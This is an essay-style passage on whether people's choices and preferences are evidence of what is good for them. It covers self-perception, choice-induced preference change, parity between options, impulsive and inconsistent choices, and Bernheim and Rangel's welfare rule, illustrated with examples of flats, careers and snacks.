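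Canal Street scores two points higher than Hill Road in her table, but after the visits she prefers Hill Road. She might realise that at Canal Street she could hear lorries in a loading yard. Quiet matters to a nurse who sleeps during the day, so she adds it to the table with a weight of 2 and gives Canal Street 3 and Hill Road 8. The totals are now 72 for Canal Street and 80 for Hill Road. Her preference helped her notice something that her standard had left out. If she realises instead that she visited Hill Road on a sunny Saturday and Canal Street in the rain after a night shift, she has good reason to discount her preference and keep the table as it was.

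She may find no explanation. The poster study suggests she shouldn't then dismiss her preference, since people can like something for features they find hard to put into words. But she shouldn't dismiss the table either. The best she can do is weigh the two, as her colleague did.

Nadia could easily cheat by moving a point of weight from rent to light because she wants Hill Road to win. The new total would then follow from her preference, so it would give her no further reason to think Hill Road better. She can guard against this by trying the new weights on flats she has already lived in. If they rank the bright flat that she could barely afford above the cheap one where she was happy, she has probably given light too much weight.

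Rast would ask for more than a fit between Nadia's standard and her preferences. He argues that when people's intuitions about a standard conflict, they can't settle the matter by themselves, and we have to compare the theories behind the rival standards by how coherent they are and how much they explain. A similar problem arises even when nothing conflicts. Suppose Nadia grew up in a family that cared a great deal about a smart address. She may give "good area" a high weight and also feel drawn to flats in good areas. The agreement between her table and her preference is then weak evidence, because her upbringing would have produced both whether or not a smart address was good for her.

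## Whether we learn what is better by choosing

Suppose Nadia stops trying to reconcile her table with her liking for Hill Road and signs the lease there. Her colleague can treat her choice as evidence about the flats, but it is less clear that she can. If she signed because she liked Hill Road more after the visits, she already knew she liked it, so she learns nothing new by signing. She can learn something from her choice only if it came partly from a source she couldn't otherwise consult, or if she learns from what happens next.

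Some psychologists think that people learn from their own actions all the time. Others have found that choosing something makes people like it more, which would make them poor judges of what they chose. A few philosophers think that choosing an option can make it the one a person has most reason to take, in which case there was nothing to find out beforehand.

### Reading one's own behaviour

In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often infer their own attitudes from what they do, just as they would infer a stranger's. A woman who is asked whether she likes swimming may notice that she has gone every Thursday for a year and conclude that she must. According to Bem's self-perception theory, people make these inferences because they can't directly observe what causes their behaviour.

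People also infer their preferences from false evidence about what they chose. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people tasted jams and chose a favourite. The experimenters secretly switched the jams, and people then justified a choice they had not made. The reasons they gave could not have been what moved them.

Even when self-perception works, a person learns from it only what she prefers. The swimmer still needs some reason to think that what she prefers is good for her. Fiery Cushman tries to give one in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). Rationalization is the habit of inventing, after acting, the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and then adopting them. Cushman argues that rationalizing, which psychologists usually regard as a fault, is useful because people act partly on instincts,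 habits and social norms, which contain information that reasoning lacks.

For example, a woman who knows nothing about snakes recoils from one by instinct. If she then asks what belief would have made recoiling sensible, she may conclude that snakes are dangerous, which is true of many of them. The belief that snakes shoot crossbows would explain her reaction equally well, but she settles on danger from biting because she already knows that animals bite and can't use crossbows. Cushman thinks that rationalization roughly follows Bayes' rule, combining how well a belief would explain the act with how plausible the belief was to begin with.

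Norms can be informative too. In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood. Most of these are toxic, though some are harmless related species. Most mothers follow the rule without knowing about the toxins. A mother who infers that the forbidden seafood is dangerous will usually be right, and she can then work out that she shouldn't feed it to a sick family member either.

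Habits are harder to explain, because the experiences that form a habit should also have informed the person's beliefs. Cushman answers that people forget. Someone may remember disliking a restaurant without remembering anything she ate there, so her reluctance to go back is evidence about the restaurant, even for her. If she remembered that the fish had made her ill, her reluctance would add no further evidence.

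All this depends on Cushman's assumption that instincts, habits and norms generally promote survival and reproduction. It supports beliefs better than it supports desires. Snakes bite regardless of what anyone wants, so the woman can check her new belief against what happens to other people. If she finds herself seeking admiration and concludes that it is worth having, she has learned at most that seeking it helped her ancestors. She must still answer Street's question of whether what helped them is also good.

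Rationalization can also turn a slip into a lasting mistake. Cushman imagines someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room. If she decides that she never wanted cookies, she has made her desires worse. Cushman accepts that such things happen, and claims only that rationalization is useful on average. But the person has to know whether her action came from a good habit or a slip before she can tell what to learn from it, and on Bem's view she can't see where it came from.

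Other psychologists think that people rationalize to persuade others, and that someone who believes her own story tells it more convincingly. Cushman thinks this may be part of the explanation. The larger that part is, the more a person's adopted desires will reflect what makes her look good rather than the information stored in her habits.

### Learning from what follows

In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram argues that people learn what matters from experience, generalising from particular cases much as they do about matters of fact. Pleasure and displeasure are among the signs they go by. After a month in Hill Road, Nadia may notice how much she enjoys having breakfast in the sun. She may then conclude that light matters more to her than she assumed when she gave it a weight of 2, and look for it in her next flat.

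On this view, her choice gave her access to the evidence but was not itself evidence. She would have learned as much about the light if a lottery had assigned her the flat. The view therefore avoids Cushman's assumption that her habits are sound. It also gives people a way to correct the predictions they made before choosing about how they would feel, which are often wrong.

However, Nadia lives in only one of the flats, so she will probably notice if she was wrong to choose Hill Road but may never find out if she was wrong to reject Canal Street. A man who decides at ten that he hates olives, and never eats another, has the same problem. People who learn only from the options they choose will tend to correct their mistaken likes but not their mistaken dislikes.

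Nadia's enjoyment also has to depend on the flat itself. If she would have come to enjoy any flat simply because she had chosen it, her pleasant breakfasts are little evidence of whether she chose well.

### Coming to like what one chose

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm published an experiment that seemed to show people doing this. In his design, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. Psychologists measure this "spreading of alternatives" by subtracting the change in the rejected item's rating from the change in the chosen item's.

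The usual explanation is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Someone who has chosen the toaster feels uncomfortable about the radio's good points, and reduces the discomfort by thinking better of the toaster and worse of the radio. Over the next fifty years, researchers reported the effect in many groups, including four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the design would produce the effect even if nobody's preferences changed. Their objection needs only three assumptions: ratings are right on average, any single rating is imprecise, and people's choices depend at least partly on what they like. Suppose a woman's real liking for the toaster is 7.4 and for the radio 6.6, and she rates both as 7. She chooses the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 7.4 and 6.6. The toaster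 has gained 0.4 and the radio has lost 0.4, a spread of 0.8, although she likes each as much as before. If people in her position choose the item they like more only three times in four, the average spread is still 0.4.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, confirmed this with a simulation. They gave simulated participants fixed preferences for 80 items and added random noise to their ratings and choices. Over 10,000 repetitions, ratings of the chosen items rose relative to those of the rejected ones. This shift was large when the two items had the same initial rating and barely noticeable when one was clearly more attractive. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, since an easy choice causes little discomfort, but noise alone can produce it, so finding it in real people doesn't support the theory.

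Researchers have since used better designs. Chen and Risen added a control group who rated the items twice before choosing. Their ratings also spread apart in favour of the items they later chose, which must be the statistical effect because they had not yet made a choice. In Chen and Risen's first experiment, people who chose between the two ratings did not show a larger spread than this control group. In a second, which made the choice more important, the difference was marginal (p = 0.06).

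In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed too briefly to read, but actually showed them meaningless strings of letters. The choices therefore couldn't reflect what people liked. People still liked a destination more after they believed they had chosen it, but not when a computer made the choice.

Izuma and Murayama combined four experiments that dealt with the problem and estimated the effect at 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier analysis of 18 studies had estimated it at 0.61. If two groups differ by 0.61 standard deviations, a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one about 67 per cent of the time. With a difference of 0.26, this falls to about 57 per cent. So choosing probably does change what people like, but much less than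 psychologists had thought. The evidence is limited, because there were only four experiments, all small, and two of them reached significance only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction.

Chen and Risen's objection weakens the case for dissonance theory but supports the idea that people learn from choosing. The spread in ratings appears without any change in liking because the choice reveals a difference that the ratings did not show. A woman who gave the toaster and the radio the same score, then chose the toaster, has learned which she liked more.

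The same objection weakens part of Cushman's case against Bem. Bem held that people revise only their opinion of what they want. Cushman replies that rationalization must change the desires themselves, because people who have chosen an item choose it more often later. But people would also do this if they had liked the item more all along. Sharot's experiment is better evidence for Cushman, since the original choices there were meaningless. But it also counts against the idea that we learn what is better through rationalization, because people would have raised their opinion of whichever place they thought they had picked, Greece or Thailand, regardless of the merits of either.

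### Choices that settle the matter

Leila has offers to train as a corporate lawyer and as a philosopher. Law would give her more security and philosophy more freedom, and she can't decide how much each should count. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick argued that often there is no answer to find until the person decides.

According to Nozick, the reasons for and against an act usually have no exact weights in advance, and Leila gives them weights as she decides. He compared this with measurement in quantum mechanics, which on the orthodox interpretation gives a particle a definite position it didn't have before. He also compared the weights with a legal precedent, because by choosing law Leila would tentatively commit herself to giving security the same weight in later decisions.

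If Nozick is right, Leila's choice can't reveal that security mattered more than freedom before she chose. It can still help an observer predict whether she will later take a safe job over an interesting one.

One objection to Nozick's account is that it makes choosing well too easy. If Nadia adjusted the weights in her table to make Hill Road win, she would be cheating even if she called it a decision. The account is most plausible where the person's circumstances leave the weights open.

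Ruth Chang builds this restriction into her view, for example in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013). She thinks people can create reasons by an act of will, but only when the reasons they already have don't settle what to do. If Leila commits herself to law, she gives herself a new reason to be a lawyer, and she may then have most reason to be one. But she can't make a plainly worse career the right one by committing to it. If she takes the law offer only because her parents expect it, Chang would say she is drifting.

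Leila's parents would see her accept the same offer in both cases. Even if they knew she had committed herself to law, they could not infer that it was the better career when she started thinking about it. On Chang's account, her commitment could make a difference only because law was not better then. They also could not infer that law is better for her now, because a person can have most reason to do something without being better off for doing it.

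Chang thinks reasons can fail to settle a choice even when the options are not equally good. If Leila's options were equally good, she might as well toss a coin, but most people facing a choice like hers would think that absurd.

### Options of which neither is better

Chang's case for it starts with the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974. Her version also concerns a legal and a philosophical career. Suppose neither is the better career for Leila, and the law firm then raises its offer by $1,000 a year.

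1. Law is not better than philosophy, and philosophy is not better than law.
2. Law with the extra $1,000 is better than law without it.
3. Law with the extra $1,000 is still not better than philosophy.
4. If law and philosophy were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than philosophy.
5. So law and philosophy are not equally good.
6. So neither career is better than the other, and they are not equally good either.

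Many philosophers have concluded that the two careers are incomparable. Chang thinks they are on a par, meaning that they can be compared even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. To show that they are comparable, she would start with a career in philosophy so dismal that it is clearly worse than law, then improve it in small steps, each in a single respect, until it becomes the career Leila has been offered. A small improvement in one respect shouldn't make comparable things incomparable, so the final career is comparable with law too.

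Rabinowicz (2008) warns in *Value Relations* that this looks like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. If it can be vague whether two careers are comparable, then comparability might disappear over the series without disappearing at any single step.

Thomas Raleigh raises a problem for the small-improvement argument in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. The fourth step is a form of transitivity, and the conclusion contradicts completeness, the principle that of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Somebody who is sure of completeness can accept the first three steps, infer from completeness that law and philosophy are equally good, and conclude that the fourth step is false. Both principles are standard axioms of decision theory, and Raleigh argues that the case of the two careers gives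 no reason to give up one rather than the other.

One can state the argument without mentioning transitivity, by saying that we may always substitute one of two equally good options for the other. Raleigh points out that this assumption implies the fourth step, so it doesn't help. He also mentions a study by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter (2016) suggesting that most people faced with such hard choices would violate transitivity.

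It may matter whether the small-improvement argument is about preferences or about value. People are often indifferent between two things because they can't detect the difference. Someone may not care whether her coffee contains one more grain of sugar, or one more after that, yet care a great deal about a hundred. Indifference of this kind is therefore not transitive. But if two careers are equally good, it is hard to see how a third could be better than one and not the other, which is a reason to favour transitivity for value. Raleigh argues that the small-improvement argument needs some such reason from outside, and he seems right.

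Donald Regan denies that a rational person could be in Leila's position. He thinks she should say only that she is *uncertain* which career is better. If she suspects one is far better but doesn't know which, an extra $1,000 won't settle her choice. This explains her hesitation without positing a new relation between the careers, and is probably the right explanation for many hard choices. It is less convincing when further information leaves the choice as hard as before.

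### When opposite preferences are both reasonable

Rabinowicz explains parity by analysing value in terms of the preferences that rationality requires or permits. He assumes that the person is familiar with the options, since nobody has to prefer the better of two things she knows nothing about.

| How x and y are related | Attitudes of a rational person who knows both |
|---|---|
| x is better than y | She must prefer x |
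| x and y are equally good | She must be indifferent |
| x and y are on a par | She may prefer x, and she may prefer y |
| x and y are incomparable | She may not prefer either or be indifferent |

If the careers are on a par, one graduate may prefer law and another who knows the same facts may prefer philosophy, and neither has made a mistake.

Rabinowicz took this idea from Joshua Gert, but he rejects how Gert developed it. Gert gave each option a range of permissible strengths of preference, and counted one option as better only if the bottom of its range was above the top of the other's. Suppose the range for law is 10–40, and the extra $1,000 shifts it to 11–41. The ranges overlap, so Gert's rule implies that the extra money doesn't make the job better.

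Rabinowicz considers whole rankings instead. Suppose that rationality permits exactly these three, with the best career first:

- law with the extra $1,000, law, philosophy
- law with the extra $1,000, philosophy, law
- philosophy, law with the extra $1,000, law

The better-paid law job is above the other law job in all three rankings, so it is better. Philosophy is above each of the law jobs in at least one ranking and below it in at least one other, so it is on a par with both. Better pay therefore improves the law job without making it better than philosophy, as Chang said. Yet each ranking is complete and transitive, so a person who holds one of them violates neither axiom. Only the relation "better than" is incomplete, because it includes only what all the permitted rankings agree on. This doesn't refute Raleigh, since someone committed to completeness will deny that rationality permits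 more than one ranking here. But it shows how a person with complete and transitive preferences could be choosing between two options when neither is better.

One objection to this analysis, discussed by Mauro Rossi, is that strictly preferring one thing to another seems to involve judging it better. If so, a graduate who prefers law to philosophy judges that law is better. If the two careers are on a par, that judgment is false. It is odd to say that a fully informed and rational person may hold it, and odder to say that she may hold either it or its opposite, as she likes.

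The objection is serious for anyone who accepts Bradley's view that preferences are judgments of desirability. Rabinowicz can reply that a preference is only a disposition to choose. He needs to say this anyway, because if preferring something meant judging it better, his definition of "better" would be circular. But he also says that the choice must be *deliberate and reasoned*, and it is natural to think that someone who chooses law for reasons thinks the reasons for law are stronger.

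Perhaps she can prefer law without thinking that it is better. If the weights of security and freedom are not fully settled, she may give security more weight and also recognise that someone who gave it less would be equally reasonable. Hausman's definition of preference allows for this, because a ranking that guides her choices needn't include an opinion about how everyone ought to rank the same things. But preferences are then poorer evidence than they seem, because at parity a preference can be informed, considered and free of any mistake and still not be a sign that what the person prefers is better.

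### What one forced choice leaves open

Suppose Leila must accept one of the offers by Friday, and she accepts law. Her choice would look the same whether law was better and she noticed, the careers were equally good and she tossed a coin, or they were on a par and she happened to prefer law. A form that allows only the answers "A" and "B", such as a ballot paper or a questionnaire used to collect training data for an AI system, records all three cases identically.

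Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that law is better, that philosophy is better, that they are equally good, and that they are on a par. Leila would choose law with probability 0.9 if it is better, 0.1 if philosophy is better, and 0.5 if neither is. After she chooses law, the probability that law is better rises from 25 to 45 per cent, and the probability that it is not worse rises from 75 to 95 per cent. Once we allow for ties and parity, a choice is much stronger evidence that the person has avoided the worse option than that she has found a better one. Her choice also does not help distinguish equality from parity, since she was equally likely to choose law in either case.

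An observer can learn more from repeated choices, which are common when people choose between cafés but rare when they choose a career. If someone chooses café A over café B on six independent occasions, that result is about 34 times as likely if her probability of choosing A is 0.9 each time as if it is 0.5. But if she first chose A by chance and has kept going there from habit, or has come to like it slightly more because she chose it, the later visits add little evidence.

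Another way to tell indifference from the lack of a settled preference is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between the cafés should go to whichever one takes 20p off its coffee. If she sees reasons on both sides and hasn't decided between them, 20p probably won't decide it for her. Rabinowicz adds that indifferent people choose smoothly, whereas people without a settled preference tend to feel conflicted.

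| The person's attitude | When she chooses repeatedly | When one café becomes slightly better |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly prefers A | Nearly always chooses A | Still chooses A, even if B improves |
| Indifferent | Chooses either | Chooses the one that improved |
| No settled preference | Chooses either | Still chooses either |

Uncertainty produces the same results as having no settled preference, so the observer should also see what happens when the person gets more information. If she was uncertain, learning more should eventually help her decide.

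Rabinowicz also describes someone who gives up the better-paid law offer for philosophy, then gives up philosophy for the original, lower-paid law offer, and ends with something worse than she started with. She may have had no settled preference about either exchange and not looked ahead. But he points out that she may also have changed her mind between the exchanges, or had preferences that run in a circle.

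The observer can't tell from any of these observations whether someone clearly prefers a better option or has a clear preference between options that are on a par, because the person behaves the same way in both cases. She could check whether other people who know the options equally well have the opposite preference, but they may differ only because different careers suit different people. Or she could ask Leila for her reasons, including whether choosing philosophy would have been a mistake. Gert thinks that people rarely regard their own preferences as the only rational ones, so a lot of them would say it wouldn't have been.

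It is best to ask people how the options compare before they choose, since the people whose jams were switched found reasons for whichever jam they thought they had chosen. If Leila says on Thursday that either career would be sensible, and on Saturday that philosophy would have been a mistake, her Thursday answer is probably the better guide to how the careers compared. But if she calls philosophy a mistake only after five years as a lawyer, she may have learned something about law that she couldn't have known on Thursday.

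## Impulsive and unreflective preferences

Leila had several days to choose between law and philosophy. Most preferences get far less thought than hers. They can still be evidence of which option is better, though people often dismiss them for lack of thought. A choice can lack thought in several ways, and some of these weaken it as evidence much more than others.

### Four tubs of ice cream

Four people each buy a tub of ice cream. Amir is hungry and grabs one before he thinks to compare it with anything else. Beth has resolved to give up ice cream and buys a tub while thinking that she shouldn't. Carla has bought the same tub every Friday for years and has never asked herself why. Dan buys his because it is labelled "90 per cent fat-free", and wouldn't have bought it if it had been labelled "10 per cent fat".

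Amir acted on impulse, moved by a momentary desire before he had compared his options. What his choice shows depends on what set off the desire. If it was the bright light over the freezer, he would have taken whatever lay under the light, so the likelihood ratio of his choice is about 1. If it was hunger, his choice is some evidence that eating would do him good, because people usually get hungry when they need food. It is much weaker evidence that ice cream would do him more good than the sandwiches in the next aisle, which he never considered.

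Beth showed weakness of will. She would probably have given in to her craving whether or not the ice cream was good for her, so the purchase by itself is almost no evidence. But someone who learns that she bought it *against her own judgment* also learns what her judgment was. If that judgment is evidence against buying, with a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability that buying was better for her should fall from 50 to 25 per cent. The shopkeeper sees only the sale, so he may raise his estimate when he ought to lower it.

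Carla's preference is unreflective, but it could still be good evidence. She has had hundreds of Fridays to notice if she stopped enjoying the ice cream. If she tried several brands in the first year and came back to this one, her preference reflects what she learned then, even if she has forgotten it. But it is only weak evidence that this brand is better than the others if she took the first tub by chance and never tried another.

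Dan's preference would reverse under another description of the same facts, so it can't be evidence about those facts. But an observer seldom knows which shoppers are like Dan. Suppose half of shoppers follow the label, and the other half ignore it and do what is better for them 80 per cent of the time. With the flattering label, a shopper buys with probability 0.9 if buying is better for him and 0.6 if it isn't, so he is only 1.5 times as likely to buy when buying is better. A shopper who leaves the tub behind despite the label must be one who ignores it, and he is four times as likely to leave it when leaving it is better for him as when it isn't.

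### The unwilling addict

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a more extreme version of Beth's predicament. A drug addict who hates his addiction wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition. When the addict takes the drug anyway, he feels that something other than his own will has made him do it.

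Frankfurt contrasts the unwilling addict with one who takes the drug just as regularly but doesn't care which of his desires wins. An observer would record the same choices from both men. On Hausman's definition, both prefer the drug, because a preference is a total ranking that takes in everything that influences a choice. Yet the unwilling addict disowns his preference, and it would be strange to tell him that his conduct shows what is good for him.

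Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, and disowning a desire doesn't prove that its object is bad. A man whose parents taught him that dancing is sinful may wish he didn't want to dance. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is only one more desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. An observer should weigh the addict's wish to be free of his craving against the craving itself, as another piece of evidence. The wish is usually better evidence, because the drug would produce the craving whether or not taking it did him any good.

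### A snack for next week

People who are not addicts also want different things depending on how soon they will get them. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, shops and a hospital. The healthy options were an apple and a banana, and the unhealthy ones included crisps and Mars bars. Each person chose a snack to receive in a week. A week later, the researchers returned and let everyone choose again, this time for a snack they would get immediately, without mentioning the earlier choice.

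They also varied how hungry people were. People chose in advance either just after lunch or in the late afternoon, and the snack arrived at one of the same two times. The table shows how many people in each group of 50 chose an unhealthy snack. The last column is reconstructed from the percentages who changed their minds.

| When choosing in advance | When the snack arrived | Unhealthy, in advance | Unhealthy, on the spot |
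|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 39 | 46 |
| Hungry | After lunch | 22 | 41 |
| After lunch | Hungry | 27 | 44 |
| After lunch | After lunch | 13 | 35 |

How hungry someone is today doesn't affect which snack will suit her after lunch next week. Yet when people chose a snack for that time, 22 of those who were hungry picked something unhealthy, compared with 13 of those who had just eaten. To that extent, their advance choices were evidence of the time of day when the researchers arrived.

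Choices changed more when the snacks were in front of people. The number choosing something unhealthy rose from 101 out of 200 to about 166. About 70 of the 99 who had chosen fruit switched, but only about 5 of the 101 who had chosen an unhealthy snack did.

Read and van Leeuwen explain the change by supposing that people give extra weight to immediate outcomes. In their example, a healthy option brings 25 units of benefit at first and 200 later, while an unhealthy one brings 100 at each time. Someone who counts later benefits at half their value scores the healthy option at 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one at 100 + 50 = 150. But if she has to wait for both options, she halves all the benefits, and the healthy option scores 112.5 to the unhealthy one's 100.

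The healthy option brings 225 units in total and the unhealthy one 200, so on these figures the choice made in advance is better than the one made on the spot. But the figures are only an illustration, and nobody measured whether the people who ate fruit were better off.

The advance choices may also be biased. People who were hungry on both occasions knew how hunger felt when they chose for the following week, yet they still chose fruit more often for next week than for now. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, demanding more self-control of their future selves than they do of themselves today. Choosing an apple for next week requires no sacrifice today, so the choice may show only what a person thinks she ought to want.

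### Limits on social media

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song looked for a similar conflict in everyday phone use. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), they installed an app on the phones of about 2,000 American adults to record their time on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and similar services. One randomly chosen group could use the app to set themselves daily limits. They cut their use by about 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks, without being paid to do so.

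Another randomly chosen group was paid to use these services less for three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day during that time, and by about 19 minutes a day in the three weeks afterwards. If their earlier use had simply reflected how much they valued social media each day, it should have returned to its old level when the payments stopped, so some of it seems to have been habit.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. In the model, a self-control problem is a gap between how much people use social media and how much they would have chosen in advance, so the estimate measures harm only if the advance preference is the right one.

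A later experiment gives some independent evidence about that. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 American election. Those who left Facebook for six weeks reported a better emotional state than those who left for one week, by 0.06 standard deviations. For Instagram the difference was 0.04. With a difference of 0.06, a random member of the six-week group feels better than a random member of the one-week group about 52 per cent of the time. So if feeling better is a fair measure, the advance preference for less social media seems to track what is better for people, but the benefit is small.

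### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In the snack and social media studies, people changed their minds as the moment of consumption approached. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people can also rank the same things in opposite ways depending on how someone asks. For *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they constructed pairs of bets with almost equal average payoffs, such as these:

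- a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average
- a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average

In the first experiment, 173 students chose whether they would rather play the safe bet or the long shot in each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Whenever they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students (73 per cent) reversed their preference by putting a higher price on the long shot.

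Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the students had been careless or had too little at stake. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with real money and better controls, and the reversals remained. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later traced most reversals to people pricing the long shot too high.

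That is a reason to trust the prices less than the choices. The choices aren't necessarily very good evidence, since a person can avoid one bias and still be poor at judging risk. Someone who had heard only the prices would have had no reason to doubt them. An observer who asks for a ranking in two ways can at least discover that the method of asking matters, even if she can't tell which answer to believe.

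### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to use inconsistent choices without deciding which ones express a person's true preferences. They use the term "ancillary conditions" for features of a setting that they treat as irrelevant to welfare. One example is how far ahead a person chooses a snack. Her hunger when she eats it is not an ancillary condition, because eating an apple when hungry is a different experience from eating one after lunch.

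Their rule counts one option as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Amir's office lets him choose snacks, sometimes a week ahead and sometimes on the spot, and he will be equally hungry whenever he eats.

| Snacks available | Chosen a week ahead | Chosen on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, rice cake | Apple | Apple |
| Apple, chocolate | Apple | Chocolate |
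| Chocolate, rice cake | Chocolate | Rice cake, which he mistook for the chocolate |
| All three | Apple | Chocolate |

Amir never takes the rice cake when he could have an apple, so the apple is unambiguously better for him. He sometimes chooses an apple over chocolate and sometimes chocolate over an apple, so the rule doesn't rank those two. His choices between chocolate and the rice cake also conflict, but he took the rice cake by mistake. If that choice is excluded, the rule ranks chocolate above the rice cake.

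Bernheim and Rangel would set aside that choice because Amir misperceived his options. In a later paper, Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if the person understood her options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and would choose another option if she understood them correctly. Amir didn't read the label, and he takes the chocolate when he knows which snack is which. With the mistaken choice set aside, chocolate is unambiguously better for him than the rice cake.

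Both parts of the test are necessary, because a person can misread the options and still take the one she would have chosen otherwise. Bernheim rejects regret as a test because it arbitrarily favours a person's later view over her earlier one. His clearest example of a mistake is an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road, though she knows that traffic comes from the right. We can identify her mistake without a theory of her true preferences, because she has misjudged where the traffic is.

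The rule also works when choices run in a circle. Suppose someone offered two options at a time takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, but takes A when offered all three. She has taken A with C available, so C is not unambiguously better than A. The rule ranks A above B and B above C, but does not rank A against C. It can never produce a full circle, because a person offered all the options in the circle has to take one of them.

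If we apply the rule to the Amsterdam study and treat each person's two choices as all the choices there are, the unhealthy snack was better for about 96 people and fruit was better for about 29. The rule doesn't rank the two snacks for the other 75, who changed their minds and for whom we most wanted an answer. Bernheim and Rangel accept such gaps because they think choices alone can't settle which of the two choices to favor. Some people would favor the advance choice because it is free of temptation, while others would say that we appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of us.

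Bernheim and Rangel also don't think a person can settle which of her choices should count by making a further choice. If Beth decides on Monday that her Monday resolutions should overrule her Friday cravings, she makes that decision away from the freezer, just as she made the resolutions. Their reasoning resembles Watson's objection to Frankfurt that a desire about one's desires is just another desire.

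The rule doesn't discount choices merely because they are weak-willed. Beth knows what ice cream is, so she hasn't misread her options. For drugs, Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence that addictive substances disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so that addicts who see those cues choose based on badly processed information. An economist should then look at what addicts choose in other situations, such as when they commit in advance to staying clean. This would explain why the unwilling addict's drug-taking is weak evidence of what is better for him, but it requires neuroscientific evidence that nobody has about Beth.

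Bernheim and Rangel suggest that choices should guide policy simply because they are choices, not because they reveal something else. But their rule also makes some sense as a way of collecting evidence, because when someone makes the same choice under different conditions, the differences between those conditions can't explain it. Among the ice cream shoppers, buying under the flattering label had a ratio of only 1.5, since half of them were following the label. Someone who buys under both labels can't be following either, so the ratio rises to 4.

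If that is the reason for the rule, though, "never" is too strict. The rule gives the same result for someone who takes the apple 99 times and the chocolate once as for someone who takes each 50 times. An observer who weighed the choices as evidence would draw very different conclusions about these two people.

### Whether there is a consistent preference underneath

Economists who correct for errors in people's choices often say they are recovering what a person truly prefers. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that these true preferences may not exist. They say these economists picture each human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a shell of psychological errors.

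A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake comes first on the counter and fruit when the fruit does. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden imagine someone with the same feelings but perfect attention, knowledge and reasoning. This person might still find whatever comes first more tempting. He would have no false beliefs about the cake or the fruit, so he couldn't work out which to take by reasoning better. If so, correcting the customer's errors might not give him a stable ranking of the two.

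Fumagalli presents the objection to informed preferences as a dilemma. If these preferences are attitudes that people actually have, psychologists have no general reason to think that an inner agent exists to hold them. If they are only what people would prefer in other circumstances, they may have little to do with the welfare of people as they are. He replies that we can say how informed and consistent a preference must be, and check which preferences qualify, without assuming anything about the mental process that produced them. He cites Bernheim and Rangel's rule as an example.

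Bernheim agrees with the critics about true preferences. A person may be worried about money, pleased with a success at work, enjoying a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without having any overall sense of how well off she is. He thinks people combine such feelings into an overall judgment only when they need to make a choice or answer a question, and may weigh them differently each time. He still thinks people can be mistaken about their options, an idea that doesn't depend on a hidden ranking.

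Fumagalli's reply succeeds as a defence of the method, but it doesn't settle whether the customer should have cake or fruit. Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't rank the two, so the critics are largely right. This is awkward for someone who thinks that the customer's welfare consists in satisfying his informed preferences, but less so for someone who holds only the evidential claim, because fruit could be better for him even if no part of him prefers it. The evidence for that would have to come from elsewhere, such as his blood sugar or how he feels later in the afternoon.

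Sugden also defends preferences that people have not thought about. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that economists should ask whether people have the opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want, however inconsistent those wants are. A responsible person, in his sense, treats all her choices as her own, including ones she would have advised against a week earlier. On this view, Beth may just have wanted ice cream on Friday, and we don't need to treat her purchase as a failure.

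This is a good reason for the shop to keep selling ice cream, whether or not the ice cream was better for Beth. Sugden doesn't claim that unconsidered preferences are reliable, so his view is compatible with the evidential claim. His view also makes it harder to assume that Beth's resolution on Monday reflects her real self and her craving on Friday does not. Frankfurt's addict is a harder case for Sugden, because the addict refuses to treat the craving as his own even while he acts on it.

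### Huckleberry Finn

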